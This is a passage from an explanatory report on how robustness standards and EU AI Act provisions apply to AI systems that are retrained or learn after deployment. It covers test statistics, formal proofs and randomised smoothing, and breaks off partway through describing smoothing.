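# Robustness standards for AI systems that change after deployment: design principles and testing-based metrics

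## Robustness, standards and the ways a deployed system changes

Robustness is an AI system's ability to keep performing acceptably when its inputs or operating conditions change in specified ways. A model that reads X-rays well in the hospital where its developers tested it may read them badly when they come from a different scanner, and a model that sorts photographs correctly may fail when someone deliberately alters a few pixels. European Union law requires robustness in AI systems used in medicine, hiring, policing and other fields where errors do serious harm, and standards bodies are working on how to measure it. The usual evidence of robustness is a test in which an engineer or assessor runs the system on altered or unfamiliar data and compares its score with a required minimum.

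Such a test covers one version of a system in one setting. Many AI systems change afterward. Their providers (the companies that put them on the market) retrain or replace them, and some systems keep learning from the people who use them, so a test result can describe a version that is no longer in use. Standards can require more testing, or they can set design principles, which are rules about how a system must be built or how it may change, regardless of its test scores.

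Suppose a hospital buys an image classifier, a program that assigns each image to a category, to mark chest X-rays that show signs of tuberculosis so that a radiologist can look at those first. An outside assessor tests the classifier before the sale and issues a certificate. The provider then retrains it every month on the hospital's own cases, because the patients and machines there differ from those in the original training data. After a year, the hospital is using a version that has been retrained twelve times since the assessor tested it. How far the certificate still applies depends first on what exactly the assessor established.

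### Robustness of what, and to what

Calling a system "robust" means almost nothing without further detail. A technical report that the European standards bodies adopted from their international counterparts defines robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances, which no test could confirm. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) divides the concept into two questions: robustness of what, and robustness to what?

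The "of what" question is which of a classifier's several aspects of performance has to stay stable. Recall is the share of real cases that it finds, precision is the share of its alarms that are real, and raising one often lowers the other. A filter that picks out videos suitable for children should favour precision, since showing a harmful video is worse than leaving out a harmless one. A system that spots shoplifters may favour recall, if the shop can tolerate false alarms. In the hospital, a missed case of tuberculosis goes untreated, so recall has to stay stable, and overall accuracy can barely change even when recall collapses. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients have the disease, and the classifier now finds 8 of them where it used to find 18. If the number of false alarms hasn't changed, its accuracy has fallen by only one percentage point.

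Answering "to what" means listing the perturbations, or changes in the input or the surroundings, that the system must withstand. For medical scans these might be a different scanner model, a lower radiation dose or a larger patient. The list depends on the use. According to Tamponi and colleagues, deliberate attacks matter a great deal for a self-driving car but hardly at all for an epidemiologist forecasting the spread of a virus.

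Once both questions are answered, it is possible to write a claim that a test could refute. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) requires such a claim to name the system, the behaviour it must maintain, the conditions, and the criterion for passing. Its example is a classifier that must maintain a minimum accuracy when the test images contain random noise of a stated severity. Passing this test does not show that the classifier can handle blur, fog or a change of lighting.

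A robustness metric is a number that measures robustness, and a threshold is the value the system must meet to pass. If the hospital requires that recall fall by no more than three percentage points on images from its second scanner, the drop is the metric and three points is the threshold. This metric needs a baseline, which is performance under standard conditions, and retraining changes the baseline too. A new version that performs worse on ordinary images can therefore show a smaller drop than the previous version, and so appear more robust.

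Researchers sort perturbations into two broad classes. Adversarial robustness concerns manipulation by someone who wants the system to fail, while natural robustness concerns changes that nobody intends, such as noise, a worn sensor or a new group of patients. Many of these unintended changes are called distribution shift, meaning a difference between the data a system receives in use and the data its makers built or tested it on.

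Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies of hospital images to show how much robustness tests can differ. In the first, researchers trained a neural network to detect kidney cancer on tissue slides, then attacked it with six methods, each at three strengths, that compute small changes to an image meant to provoke a wrong answer. In the second, researchers trained a similar network to find signs of tuberculosis on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, then tested it on a collection of unaltered X-rays of different patients from the United States. Both teams compared the same score before and after the change, a measure of how well the classifier ranks diseased cases above healthy ones, but a buyer could not use either result to predict the other.

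A larger sample of ordinary cases would not close that gap. Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms point out in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023) that attack images usually lie outside the range of cases the application normally handles, so a random sample of normal cases does not measure the danger from attackers.

### From standard to certificate

A technical standard is a document in which a recognised body sets out agreed terms, requirements or test methods. ISO and IEC publish international standards, and CEN, CENELEC and ETSI publish European ones. Firms generally follow them by choice. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the European Commission has requested in support of a law and that has then been cited in the EU's Official Journal. Products that follow a harmonised standard get a presumption of conformity, which means authorities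 assume, until someone shows otherwise, that they meet the legal requirements the standard covers. A provider may demonstrate compliance another way, but without this presumption. International standards that have not been cited carry no such presumption, though they can still serve as rough guidance, as *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) notes.

Conformity assessment is the procedure for checking whether a product meets the legal requirements. Depending on the product, either the provider or a third party carries it out. A certificate is the third party's written statement that the product passed.

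Each of these pieces depends on the one before it. The law states a requirement in general terms (the EU AI Act, for example, requires an appropriate level of robustness without giving a number). The standard should turn that requirement into metrics, methods and, where possible, thresholds. The assessment applies them to an actual product, and the certificate records the outcome. If the standard specifies neither perturbations nor thresholds, the provider or the assessor has to choose them, and two certificates of robustness may mean quite different things. This is the main worry of Tamponi and colleagues, who think that standards meant for every kind of AI system will leave too much room for arbitrary choices.

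A standard can stay in force through many versions of a product, even though the test evidence came from only one of them. Owotogbe and colleagues count this among the basic difficulties of auditing robustness, because changes in the incoming data, the model or the conditions of use make earlier results less representative of the system now running.

### Requirements on design, performance and process

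A standard can include requirements other than a minimum test score. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) draws on older research into regulation to distinguish three kinds of rules. Prescriptive rules specify what a firm must do, performance-based rules set a result and let the firm choose how to achieve it, and management-based rules require a firm to assess its own risks and plan how to handle them. For an AI product, these correspond roughly to requirements on design, performance and process.

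A design requirement concerns how the system is built. For example, the hospital's classifier might have to pass every image from an unknown scanner to the radiologist without classifying it, even if it could classify such images very accurately.

A performance requirement would be that the classifier find at least 90% of tuberculosis cases in a fresh random sample of the hospital's X-rays. Nessler and colleagues want certification to centre on requirements of this type. They ask for a description of the application precise enough for an outsider to draw random cases from it, minimum scores derived from a risk analysis, and a test on cases that had no influence on the training. They think developers should decide for themselves how to assemble their training data, and they write that a rule restricting this is "at best futile and at worst counterproductive".

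Process requirements apply to the organisation. The provider might have to keep a quality management system, with a written procedure specifying who reviews reports of missed cases and who signs off a retrained version.

The three kinds overlap. For example, "Test every new version before release" is a process rule that contains a performance threshold. The distinction still matters for systems that change, because changes affect each kind differently. A score applies only to the version tested. A design rule can hold through any number of retrainings, provided none of them alters the part of the system that enforces it. A process rule stays in force throughout, but an organisation can follow it conscientiously and still release a bad model.

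### Four kinds of change

Nessler and colleagues classify AI systems as locked, updated or adaptive, depending on what happens to the model after its first assessment. This classification covers changes to the model itself, but not changes in the world around it or in the material that today's systems feed to a model while its parameters stay fixed. Adding these two gives four kinds of change.

**The world changes around a locked system.** A locked system's learned parameters, the numbers produced by training, stay fixed in use. When the hospital replaces a scanner or begins to serve a different district, the classifier gets worse even though nobody has changed it. This affects every deployed system, but the speed varies enormously. Chest X-rays change more slowly than the interests of people using a recommender system, which chooses what to show each user. *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for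 Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) follows one such system using data from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. The system's accuracy declined quickly while it ran without updates and recovered sharply after each one.

**The provider ships new versions.** An updated system is one that its provider replaces from time to time with a retrained or modified version. Any such change can improve some results and worsen others, and Nessler and colleagues hold that only a new, statistically valid test reveals its true effect. They add that once updates are fast and largely automatic, nobody can test each new version as rigorously as the original. Updates can also come from further up the supply chain. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied teams that run agents, programs in which a language model uses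 tools to carry out tasks in several steps. These teams write their prompts and evaluations around the behavior of a particular model. A newer, more capable model from the supplier can break this setup, so some teams keep an old model running beside the new one.

**The system learns in use.** A continually learning system changes its parameters or stored knowledge during use. In 2023 Nessler and colleagues wrote that nobody was seriously considering releasing self-optimising AI into the wild. They meant something more ambitious than a recommender, but the remark no longer holds if applied to systems that continuously adapt to their users.

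Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, uses one such system to choose ads in live sales broadcasts, on a service with more than 400 million daily users. *TAGR* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The system logs each request, the ads it proposed and what the user did next. A training platform continually processes this data in small batches and periodically copies the new parameters to the machines that serve users. The system also recomputes the label of every active ad once a minute, since the seller may have moved on to another product. In one comparison, updating labels to follow the broadcast brought in 1.7% more revenue than keeping them fixed. The system is part of a feedback loop, a process in which a system's outputs influence the data it later receives or learns from. Users can only click on ads that the system chose to show them, so its choices affect the clicks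 it later learns from.

**Prompts, tools, memory or retrieved data change while the weights stay fixed.** A language model's behaviour depends on its weights (the parameters of its neural network), but also on the instructions it gets, the programs it can call, the notes it has kept from earlier sessions and the documents it looks up. Changing any of these can alter the output a great deal without changing the model file, so an assessor who checked only the file would miss the change.

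Some systems fit more than one of these categories. The software company Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a post that Daily Dose of DS dates to March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that Cursor can release a new version as often as every five hours, after running it through a set of evaluations. Composer learns from use, like the system at Kuaishou, but users receive it as a series of separate versions, each tested before release. For a standard, that test probably matters more than the category, because a threshold can be applied to its results, though the test has to fit into a five-hour cycle.

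How common each kind is in 2026 depends on the industry. In recommendation and advertising, learning from users is ordinary practice. *Inherit4Rec* (2026) presents incremental training on a stream of interactions as how industrial recommenders generally work, and the recommender in the *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) trains each day on that day's behaviour. At ByteDance, Yu and colleagues found that ten minutes of training changed more than a tenth of the parameters that represent users and items.

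The fourth kind is the most common with language models. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 70% used an off-the-shelf model and steered it with prompts, without adjusting its weights. The interviews date from 2025 and the sample is small, and Pan and colleagues warn against reading their figures as fixed estimates of prevalence. However, a more recent commentary, Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?*, is consistent with their findings. It describes stored memories and revised instructions as already coming into use, because they are cheap and easy to reverse. It describes routine changes to the weights as a harder step that teams will not take until they trust the data, the regression tests and the rollback process.

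The hospital's classifier counts as an updated system. It gets a new version each month, which is slow compared with Cursor but leaves time for a proper test if enough new cases are available. It is also subject to the other kinds of change. Its patients and scanners change between retrainings. And if the radiologists who label this month's X-rays have already seen which ones the classifier marked, its past outputs can influence the labels used to train the next version.

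## What current rules and standards require of a changing system

The EU AI Act of 2024 explicitly requires robustness, but only of high-risk systems. Some of these are parts of products, such as medical devices, that are regulated under the laws listed in Annex I. The others serve sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring, policing or credit scoring. The hospital's X-ray classifier would very probably count as high-risk because it is a medical device.

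Most of the standards meant to supply the detail are still drafts, so a provider that retrains a classifier twelve times a year has to work out its duties from texts that differ widely in legal force.

### Design and measurement in the AI Act

Article 15 deals with accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity together. Most of it concerns design.

| Provision | Content | Kind of requirement |
|---|---|---|
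| 15(1) | An appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout the lifecycle | Design, aimed at a result |
| 15(2) | The Commission encourages benchmarks and measurement methods | Measurement, but no duty on providers |
| 15(3) | Providers declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use | Measurement, of accuracy |
| 15(4), on errors | As much resilience as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment | Design and organisation |
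| 15(4), on redundancy | Backup or fail-safe plans as one way to achieve robustness | Design, optional |
| 15(4), on learning | Systems that continue to learn must not let biased outputs distort their later inputs | Design |
| 15(5) | Resilience to attacks, such as poisoned training data or manipulated inputs | Design |

Article 15 requires providers to publish figures only for accuracy. A provider can comply with the paragraph on robustness without stating how far recall may fall when the scanner changes.

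The redundancy provision is also optional. In the hospital, a fail-safe plan might automatically switch radiologists back to reading X-rays in order of arrival whenever the classifier crashes or receives images it cannot process. This plan would work equally well for every retrained version.

Only the provision on feedback loops is specific to systems that learn in use. Providers must eliminate the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible, and must take measures against any loops that remain. A system can also lose robustness by learning from mislabelled new data, or by improving on common cases while getting worse on rare ones. Only the general duty in the first paragraph covers those failures.

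Under that general duty, the system must perform "consistently" throughout its lifecycle, but the Act does not define "consistently". A strict reading would bar a provider from releasing a version with lower recall than the last one, even if both versions have far higher recall than the hospital needs. A looser reading would permit any variation above the appropriate level, but nobody has specified that level.

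Article 9, on risk management, does require providers to test a high-risk system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they have defined beforehand, and to do this before the system goes on the market at the latest. Testing before release makes sense for a locked system, but for the hospital's classifier it means the clearest testing duty applies to a version that radiologists will use for only a month. Article 72 then requires the provider to run a monitoring plan, collecting performance data to check that the system still complies, but it sets no threshold either.

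### Which changes require a new assessment

Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change to a system after market entry that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, but exempts changes to a system that continues to learn if the provider determined and documented them in advance.

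The definition covers some kinds of change but not others. If the hospital buys a new scanner, the classifier has not changed, so there is no substantial modification, however badly the classifier now performs. If the provider starts offering the classifier for children's X-rays after an assessment that covered only adults, the intended purpose has changed, which is clearly a substantial modification. A new prompt or tool for a language model can also qualify, because the definition refers to the whole system and not just the model.

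Retraining is hard to classify. Suppose the new version's recall on images from the second scanner is four percentage points lower than the old version's. If a standard allowed a drop of three points, the change would plainly affect compliance. Without such a figure, the provider has to judge what level of robustness is appropriate under Article 15, which is vague. That judgement also determines, at least initially, whether the provider's own change was substantial, which is supposed to trigger a new assessment.

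Under Article 25, the provider's obligations pass to whoever makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system. If the hospital's own engineers retrained the classifier in a way that counted as a substantial modification, the hospital would become responsible for the classifier's conformity.

None of these high-risk obligations applies yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, an amending law of 8 July 2026, postponed them. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows its changes in a marked-up text of the Act. The obligations for the sensitive uses in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in the regulated products of Annex I apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. According to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), the postponement entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of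 the old deadlines.

Under Article 111 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system already on the market when the obligations for such systems begin is exempt from them until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline. The Act's recitals equate a significant design change with a substantial modification. A provider could therefore sell a high-risk classifier before the obligations begin and keep it exempt for years, as long as no retraining amounts to a substantial modification. This gives providers a reason to describe their updates as minor.

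### What the Commission asked the standards bodies to write

The Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC, two of the European standards bodies, to turn these articles into technical specifications. Its current request, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (C(2025) 3871), replaced one from 2023 after the two bodies reported significant delays. It lists ten subjects for standards, the seventh of which is robustness, and sets a deadline of 31 August 2025, ten weeks after the decision.

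Its second annex sets out what the standards must contain. The section on accuracy has four paragraphs. The standards must require providers to select, declare and reliably measure accuracy metrics and levels. Where justified, the standards must also establish metrics for particular systems based on their purpose. The section on robustness has two sentences, which request specifications for robustness and require them to cover everything in Article 15(4), but do not mention metrics, levels or declaration.

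Systems that continue to learn are explicitly mentioned once, in the general requirements. There the European Commission wants the standards to focus mainly on the specific hazards of high-risk systems, including those that keep learning after they enter the market. It does not specify those hazards. The feedback-loop provision is included indirectly, as part of Article 15(4).

The request is also unclear about whether the standards should favour design rules or tests. One recital describes harmonised standards as "technology-neutral and performance-based", but the annex allows specifications based on technology, process or methodology. The annex also requires test procedures and objectively verifiable criteria where applicable. A standard made up largely of either design rules or tests could probably satisfy the request.

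In its 2024 brief *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, expected the robustness standard to provide testing protocols and metrics suited to the system's use. Such a standard would fill much of the gap that Article 15 leaves open. So far, international bodies have produced the closest thing to these protocols.

### The draft international standard on statistical tests

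The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Its first part is the overview report that the European bodies adopted. The second covers formal methods, which use mathematical proofs about a network, and the third covers statistical methods, which test a network on samples of data. ISO/IEC (2025) circulated the third part, ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3, as a draft for comment in December 2025.

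Under the draft, assessment begins at the inception stage, when the provider is still deciding what to build. The provider must list the perturbations the network has to withstand, justify the list, and set thresholds. Before release, it tests each perturbation separately where possible, then in meaningful combinations. For the hospital, one such combination might be a low radiation dose and a large patient, since each makes the image harder to read.

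The draft offers three ways of reaching a verdict:

- **A performance drop.** The network passes if its score falls by less than the threshold between expected and unexpected conditions.
- **A failure rate.** The provider makes a specified change to many inputs and counts how often the network reacts wrongly. With a text classifier, for example, it can swap neighbouring letters to imitate typing errors and see how often the answer changes.
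- **A probability of violation.** The provider estimates how likely the network is to break a robustness property, using sampling techniques designed to find rare failures, and compares the estimate with a critical probability.

In each case the provider must fix the limit before the assessment, which makes it harder to choose a limit to fit the results. The rule is weakened because a provider that sets no threshold at the inception stage must set one during development, "considering a baseline performance evaluation", and so can see how well an early version performs before choosing the threshold. The draft contains no numbers of its own and instead directs providers to the task, the context of use, existing knowledge and good practice.

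Two further methods may serve only to compare networks. One of them estimates the smallest perturbation that could change a network's answer. If the leading category for an input scores higher than the runner-up by a margin *g*, and this margin can change by at most *L* per unit of change in the input within a certain neighbourhood, then no perturbation in that neighbourhood smaller than *g*/*L* can alter the answer. The method estimates *L*, called a local Lipschitz constant, from samples using the statistics of extreme values, so the result is not guaranteed.

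The other method measures the curvature of the surface that the network's outputs form, on the theory that a simpler surface means a more robust network. For both methods, the ISO/IEC draft advises against using the result alone as an absolute assessment.

This restriction matters for updates. Either method could help a provider choose between February's classifier, which is in use, and March's, which is waiting for release. But March's version may be more robust than February's and still not robust enough. The provider would need one of the threshold methods to determine whether it is robust enough.

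The draft also requires testing after release for networks whose weights stay fixed. The provider must regularly collect data that represent current use and test the network against the same thresholds as before. The provider chooses how often to do this according to the risk. During installation, an engineer may reduce a network's numerical precision so that it runs on the customer's hardware, and the draft recommends checking that the network still meets its thresholds afterward.

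A separate two-sentence clause, "Continuous validation", covers networks that learn continuously. It requires the provider to assess the updated network on both the updated and the previous data distributions and to record the results. The risk assessment again determines how often the provider must do this.

Testing on both kinds of data is a good idea. A classifier that adapts to this year's patients may get worse at recognising the cases it used to handle well, and a test on new data alone would miss this. Still, the clause leaves out a lot:

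- It mentions no threshold, whereas the clause on fixed networks requires the provider to reuse the original ones. The provider has to measure and record, but nothing in the clause determines when an updated network has failed or what should happen then.
- "Previous" could mean the data from just before the latest update or the data from the original assessment. If it means the former, a classifier could lose a little ground on its original patients at every update without any single test showing the total loss.
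- It covers only networks whose weights change continuously. The hospital's classifier keeps the same weights for a month, and then the provider replaces them.

A careful provider would probably treat each monthly version as a new network and repeat all the tests before releasing it. The draft does not clearly require this. Its re-evaluation clause requires the provider to repeat the original verification and document how both the network and its domain have changed, but only if the provider has made re-evaluation part of the system's life cycle.

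The draft does allow a system to be robust by design, for example because it hands control to a human operator in abnormal conditions. The test then measures how reliably the system detects those conditions. The hospital could keep a rule that images from an unknown scanner go straight to the radiologist, and the provider would test how many of those images the system detects. The rule and the test result together seem likely to stay valid longer than a recall score, provided that retraining does not change the detector.

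### Proofs compared with samples

In Part 2 of the series, the engineer instead describes the network as a mathematical function, states a property that it should have, and applies a method that returns a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. In an example from ISO/IEC (2023), a network has correctly labelled an image as a car, and the property is that it gives the same label to the image at every rotation of up to 5 degrees. A proof covers all of those rotations, including those no tester would have thought to try.

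A local property holds only around one image, so its guarantee does not extend to the next image in the test set. Global properties hold for all possible inputs, but they are harder to state. In an air traffic collision avoidance system, each input has a meaning, so an engineer can specify which values are valid, but a single pixel in an X-ray has no meaning of its own, which makes it hard to define the set of all valid X-rays in terms of pixels. Formal methods can also have trouble scaling.

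Statistical tests, by contrast, can explore the whole range of inputs and find counterexamples, as the ISO/IEC draft points out, but they cannot prove that none exist. A provider may reasonably want proofs for a few critical properties and statistical tests for everything else.

Part 3 is still a draft, as far as the public catalogues show. The Serbian standards institute's entry, ISS's *ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3*, gives 28 April 2026 as the close of voting on the draft, and ISO lists it as under development at that stage. Publication would not make it a harmonised standard. The European Commission allows CEN and CENELEC to build on international standards only where these fit the definitions, aims and obligations of the AI Act.

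### The European robustness standard

The European standard has made less progress, and both its number and its contents have changed. According to StandICT.eu's call for experts, *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements to the CEN/CLC JTC 21*, the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC planned a single standard, the AI Trustworthiness Framework, to cover logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The committee later divided the framework, and accuracy and robustness became Part 2, or prEN 18229-2. DIN, the German standards institute, lists May 2025 as the start of that project on its page *AI trustworthiness framework*.

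By October 2025 the work as a whole was so late that CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures to make the key standards available by the last quarter of 2026. One measure was to have a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. The comment period on Part 2 closed on 6 January 2026, according to its Serbian catalogue entry, ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-2:2025*.

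Robustness then dropped out of the plan for a time. In July 2026, an official overview from Luxembourg, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), listed three parts of the framework: logging, transparency and human oversight. Part 2 now covered transparency, and no part covered robustness. DIN records that two new projects began on 4 August 2026, Part 4 on accuracy and Part 5 on robustness alone.

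Part 5 is the latest stage that the catalogues show, and DIN lists no draft for it. Someone searching by title could easily think there is one, because DIN still lists Part 2 under the title "Accuracy and robustness", with a draft edition dated January 2027, although its abstract is about transparency.

Work on the standard that might specify how to measure robustness has restarted almost from the beginning, while standards on other subjects are well ahead. DIN records that the draft on human oversight went out for public comment in August 2026. Portail Qualité lists the quality management standard, EN 18286:2026, as already published. It is the first of these standards to appear, and it covers how providers should organise themselves.

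Part 5 starts just under sixteen months before the first high-risk obligations apply in December 2027. The Commission's request expires before then, on 28 February 2027, so the Commission will probably have to extend or replace it. If no robustness standard is ready in time, providers will have to show compliance by other means, without a presumption of conformity on robustness.

### Two readings of "update"

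While the standards are pending, other bodies have filled in some of the detail. Guidance from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, extends the Act's phrase "continue to learn" to periodic retraining. On that reading, the hospital's classifier counts as a system that continues to learn, although its weights stay fixed between releases.

Under AESIA's reading, the provider has to deal with feedback loops, such as the one that runs through the radiologists' labels. It can also plausibly claim the exemption for changes determined in advance, which Article 43 grants to systems that continue to learn. This reading seems better for safety, since a loop can form through monthly retraining as well as through minute-by-minute learning. But it is guidance from one national authority and does not bind the courts or the other member states.

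ETSI, the third of the European standards bodies, sets baseline cybersecurity requirements for AI models and systems in its standard EN 304 223. The requirements are grouped under principles that cover a system from design to the end of its life. The standard requires developers to treat a major update as a new version of the model and repeat the security testing and evaluation.

This rule is simpler than the one in the AI Act because the size of an update determines whether a developer must test it, so the developer doesn't first have to work out whether the update affects compliance. Its effect depends largely on what counts as major. A provider could regard its monthly retraining as routine, yet a small batch of poisoned data in a routine update could do serious damage. The rule also concerns security testing, so a classifier could pass every required test and still do badly on images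 from the second scanner.

The Commission addressed its request to CEN and CENELEC, not ETSI, but it instructed them to take ETSI's work into account, including on testing and validation. The harmonised standards could therefore include a provision of this kind.

### Criticisms of vagueness, and proposed remedies

Legal and technical scholars have objected to both the wording of Article 15 and the standards meant to clarify it. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), Nolte, Rateike and Finck interpret robustness in the Article's fourth paragraph as concerning unintended disturbances, and cybersecurity in the fifth as concerning deliberate attacks. Machine learning researchers use "robustness" for both.

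The ISO/IEC draft treats resistance to adversarial inputs as a form of robustness, so a provider that followed it would produce a single assessment. Under the AI Act, the results would fall under two different paragraphs, and the Commission has requested a separate standard for each. A provider could do well on the requirements of one paragraph and assume it had also met those of the other.

Tamponi and colleagues criticize the standards. They call the overview report that the European bodies adopted highly generic, and they doubt that ISO/IEC 24029-3 will be enough to identify and assess robustness risks across very different settings. They also object that ISO/IEC 24029-3 covers only neural networks, although the Act applies to other kinds of AI too. The December 2025 draft supports much of this criticism. It gives a workable procedure for setting and testing thresholds, but little help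 in deciding what the threshold for a tuberculosis classifier should be.

Some of the vagueness is deliberate and easy to defend. The AI Act covers X-ray classifiers, hiring software and machinery, and no single robustness figure would suit them all. Any figure written into the law would also become outdated quickly. The EU relies on technical standards to supply the detail, but the ones for robustness do not exist yet.

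Tamponi and colleagues propose standards in several layers. General standards would set common terms and principles, and field-specific standards would identify the risks at each stage of a system's life and recommend practices. A standard for chest imaging, for example, might list the scanner models, radiation doses and patient groups that every test should include. A public repository would hold the methods, and providers could add new ones and report what they had learned.

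The Commission's request leaves room for this. It permits sector-specific specifications and, at a minimum, requires a range of technical options that a provider can choose from based on the system's purpose. The obstacle is time, since the standards bodies have not yet listed even a draft of the general robustness standard. The repository would be quicker to update, but its contents would carry no presumption of conformity, so a provider that used a newly added method would get good technical advice without legal protection.

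More detail on perturbations would also solve only part of the problem for a system that changes. A chest-imaging standard could list every scanner on the market and still not specify which retrainings require a new test, which earlier data the new version must still handle, or how large a decline should block its release. The "continuous validation" clause touches on earlier data, but retesting and release would need their own rules. Field-specific standards seem the best place for them, because rules that suit an X-ray classifier updated monthly would not suit a system that changes every minute.

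## What a test or proof of robustness establishes, and how an update undoes it

A provider can support a claim of robustness in three main ways. It can run the classifier on randomly drawn cases and count the failures. It can prove mathematically that no change of a stated kind to a particular image will alter the answer. Or it can use randomised smoothing, which runs the classifier on many copies of an image with random noise added and derives a guarantee from how consistent the answers are. Each method gives evidence about one version of the model, but the methods differ in what else they cover.

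| Evidence | Model version | Inputs | Perturbations | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random test | The version tested | A stated population, on average | Those that occur in the population or that the tester adds | A confidence level, such as 95% |
| Formal proof | One set of weights | One image at a time | Every one in a defined region | Complete, if the proof software is correct |
| Randomised smoothing | One network plus a voting procedure | One image at a time | Every one up to a certain size | A confidence level, such as 99.9% |

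### Testing on random cases

Suppose the hospital wants evidence that its classifier makes a serious error on fewer than 1 in 1,000 X-rays. An assessor draws *n* X-rays independently and at random, and the classifier makes no serious error on any of them. If its true failure rate were *p*, the chance of such a clean run would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The assessor wants *n* to be large enough that this chance is no more than some small number α:

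(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ α, and therefore *n* ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.001 and α = 0.05, the formula gives 2,994.2, so the assessor needs 2,995 X-rays. The 95% confidence level means that a classifier with a failure rate of 0.1% or more would pass such a test at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that this classifier has a 95% chance of being good enough.

A good classifier can also easily fail the test. A classifier with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 cases without a failure. The assessor could decide in advance to allow one failure, but would then need about 4,740 cases for the same confidence.

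Only patients who have tuberculosis count toward a claim about missed cases. If 20 in 1,000 patients have the disease, finding 2,995 patients with it requires X-raying about 150,000 people. A much weaker claim, that recall is above 90%, requires 29 patients with the disease and no misses, which means X-raying about 1,450 people.

If every monthly version has to be tested from scratch, even the claim about serious errors on all X-rays requires 12 × 2,995 = 35,940 new cases a year, each with a reliable diagnosis to compare against. A hospital that X-rays 1,000 patients a month would need three months to collect enough cases for one version, and by then the provider would have replaced it.

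Pooling the cases doesn't solve this. If the assessor spreads 2,995 cases evenly over the year's twelve versions and sees no failures, the result supports an average failure rate below 0.1% across the twelve. But each version was tested on only about 250 cases, which support a failure rate below 1.2%, so a single bad version could easily go unnoticed.

Nessler and colleagues consider fixed test sets a fallacy, although reusing one set of X-rays every month would be cheaper. When a certificate depends on the same cases every time, nobody can rule out that information about them has leaked into the training process, through the data or the engineers' knowledge. This risk is particularly high for the hospital's provider, because it trains on the hospital's own X-rays.

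Nessler and colleagues accept some ways to reduce testing effort, such as using synthetic cases or drawing more cases from critical regions, if a precise mathematical argument supports them for the specific application. For many applications, though, they think a large number of independent test cases is unavoidable.

### Proofs about one set of weights

Formal verification usually proves local robustness, as with the rotated image of a car. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) defines this property using an image *x*₀, a region *I*(*x*₀) of altered versions of it, and a condition ψ on the output, such as "the highest score goes to tuberculosis". The network *N* is locally robust if *N*(*z*) satisfies ψ for every *z* in *I*(*x*₀). The region might contain every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a small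 amount, or every image in which at most ten pixels have changed by any amount.

Such a region holds far too many images to test one by one, so proof software, called a verifier, works with ranges of values. For example, a toy model might compute a tuberculosis score of 3*a* − 2*b* from two measurements of an X-ray and mark the image if the score is positive. For one patient, *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.4, so the score is 1.0. If each measurement can vary by up to 0.1 in either direction, the lowest possible score is 3 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5, which is still positive. This proves that no variation of that size makes the model miss the patient.

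After retraining, the score is 2.4*a* − 2.6*b*. The lowest score in the region is now 2.4 × 0.5 − 2.6 × 0.5 = −0.1, so there is a variation of the image that makes the model miss the patient. A test on the original image would not have revealed this, because the model still marks that image, with a score of 0.4. The old proof used the numbers 3 and 2, which the new model doesn't contain.

In a real network, the verifier carries such ranges through many layers of neurons. Most of the networks in this research use the ReLU operation, which turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. When a neuron's range includes both negative and positive values, a fast verifier has to approximate. After several layers, its ranges may be too wide to prove a property that is true.

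A complete verifier avoids this by splitting the problem into two cases, one with the neuron active and one with it inactive, and splitting on other neurons where necessary. This method, called branch and bound, always reaches an answer given enough time, but the number of cases can double with every neuron it splits.

Formal verification therefore assumes that training has stopped. *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (Cheng and Yan, 2020) defines the problem only for networks with fixed parameters. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) likewise limits its analysis of certification to systems that finish learning before they enter service. The group behind it, which included members from Airbus, Renault, Thales and the French railways, considered this a reasonable first step. Kuaishou's advertising system receives new parameters while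 it is running, so a proof for it would have to be finished before the next set arrived.

### Randomised smoothing

Complete verifiers struggle with large networks. Randomised smoothing scales better because it needs only the network's answers. Ugare, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification*, describe the standard procedure:

1. Make many copies of an image and add random noise to each. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
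2. Run the network on every copy and take the most common answer. The network together with this vote is called the smoothed classifier.
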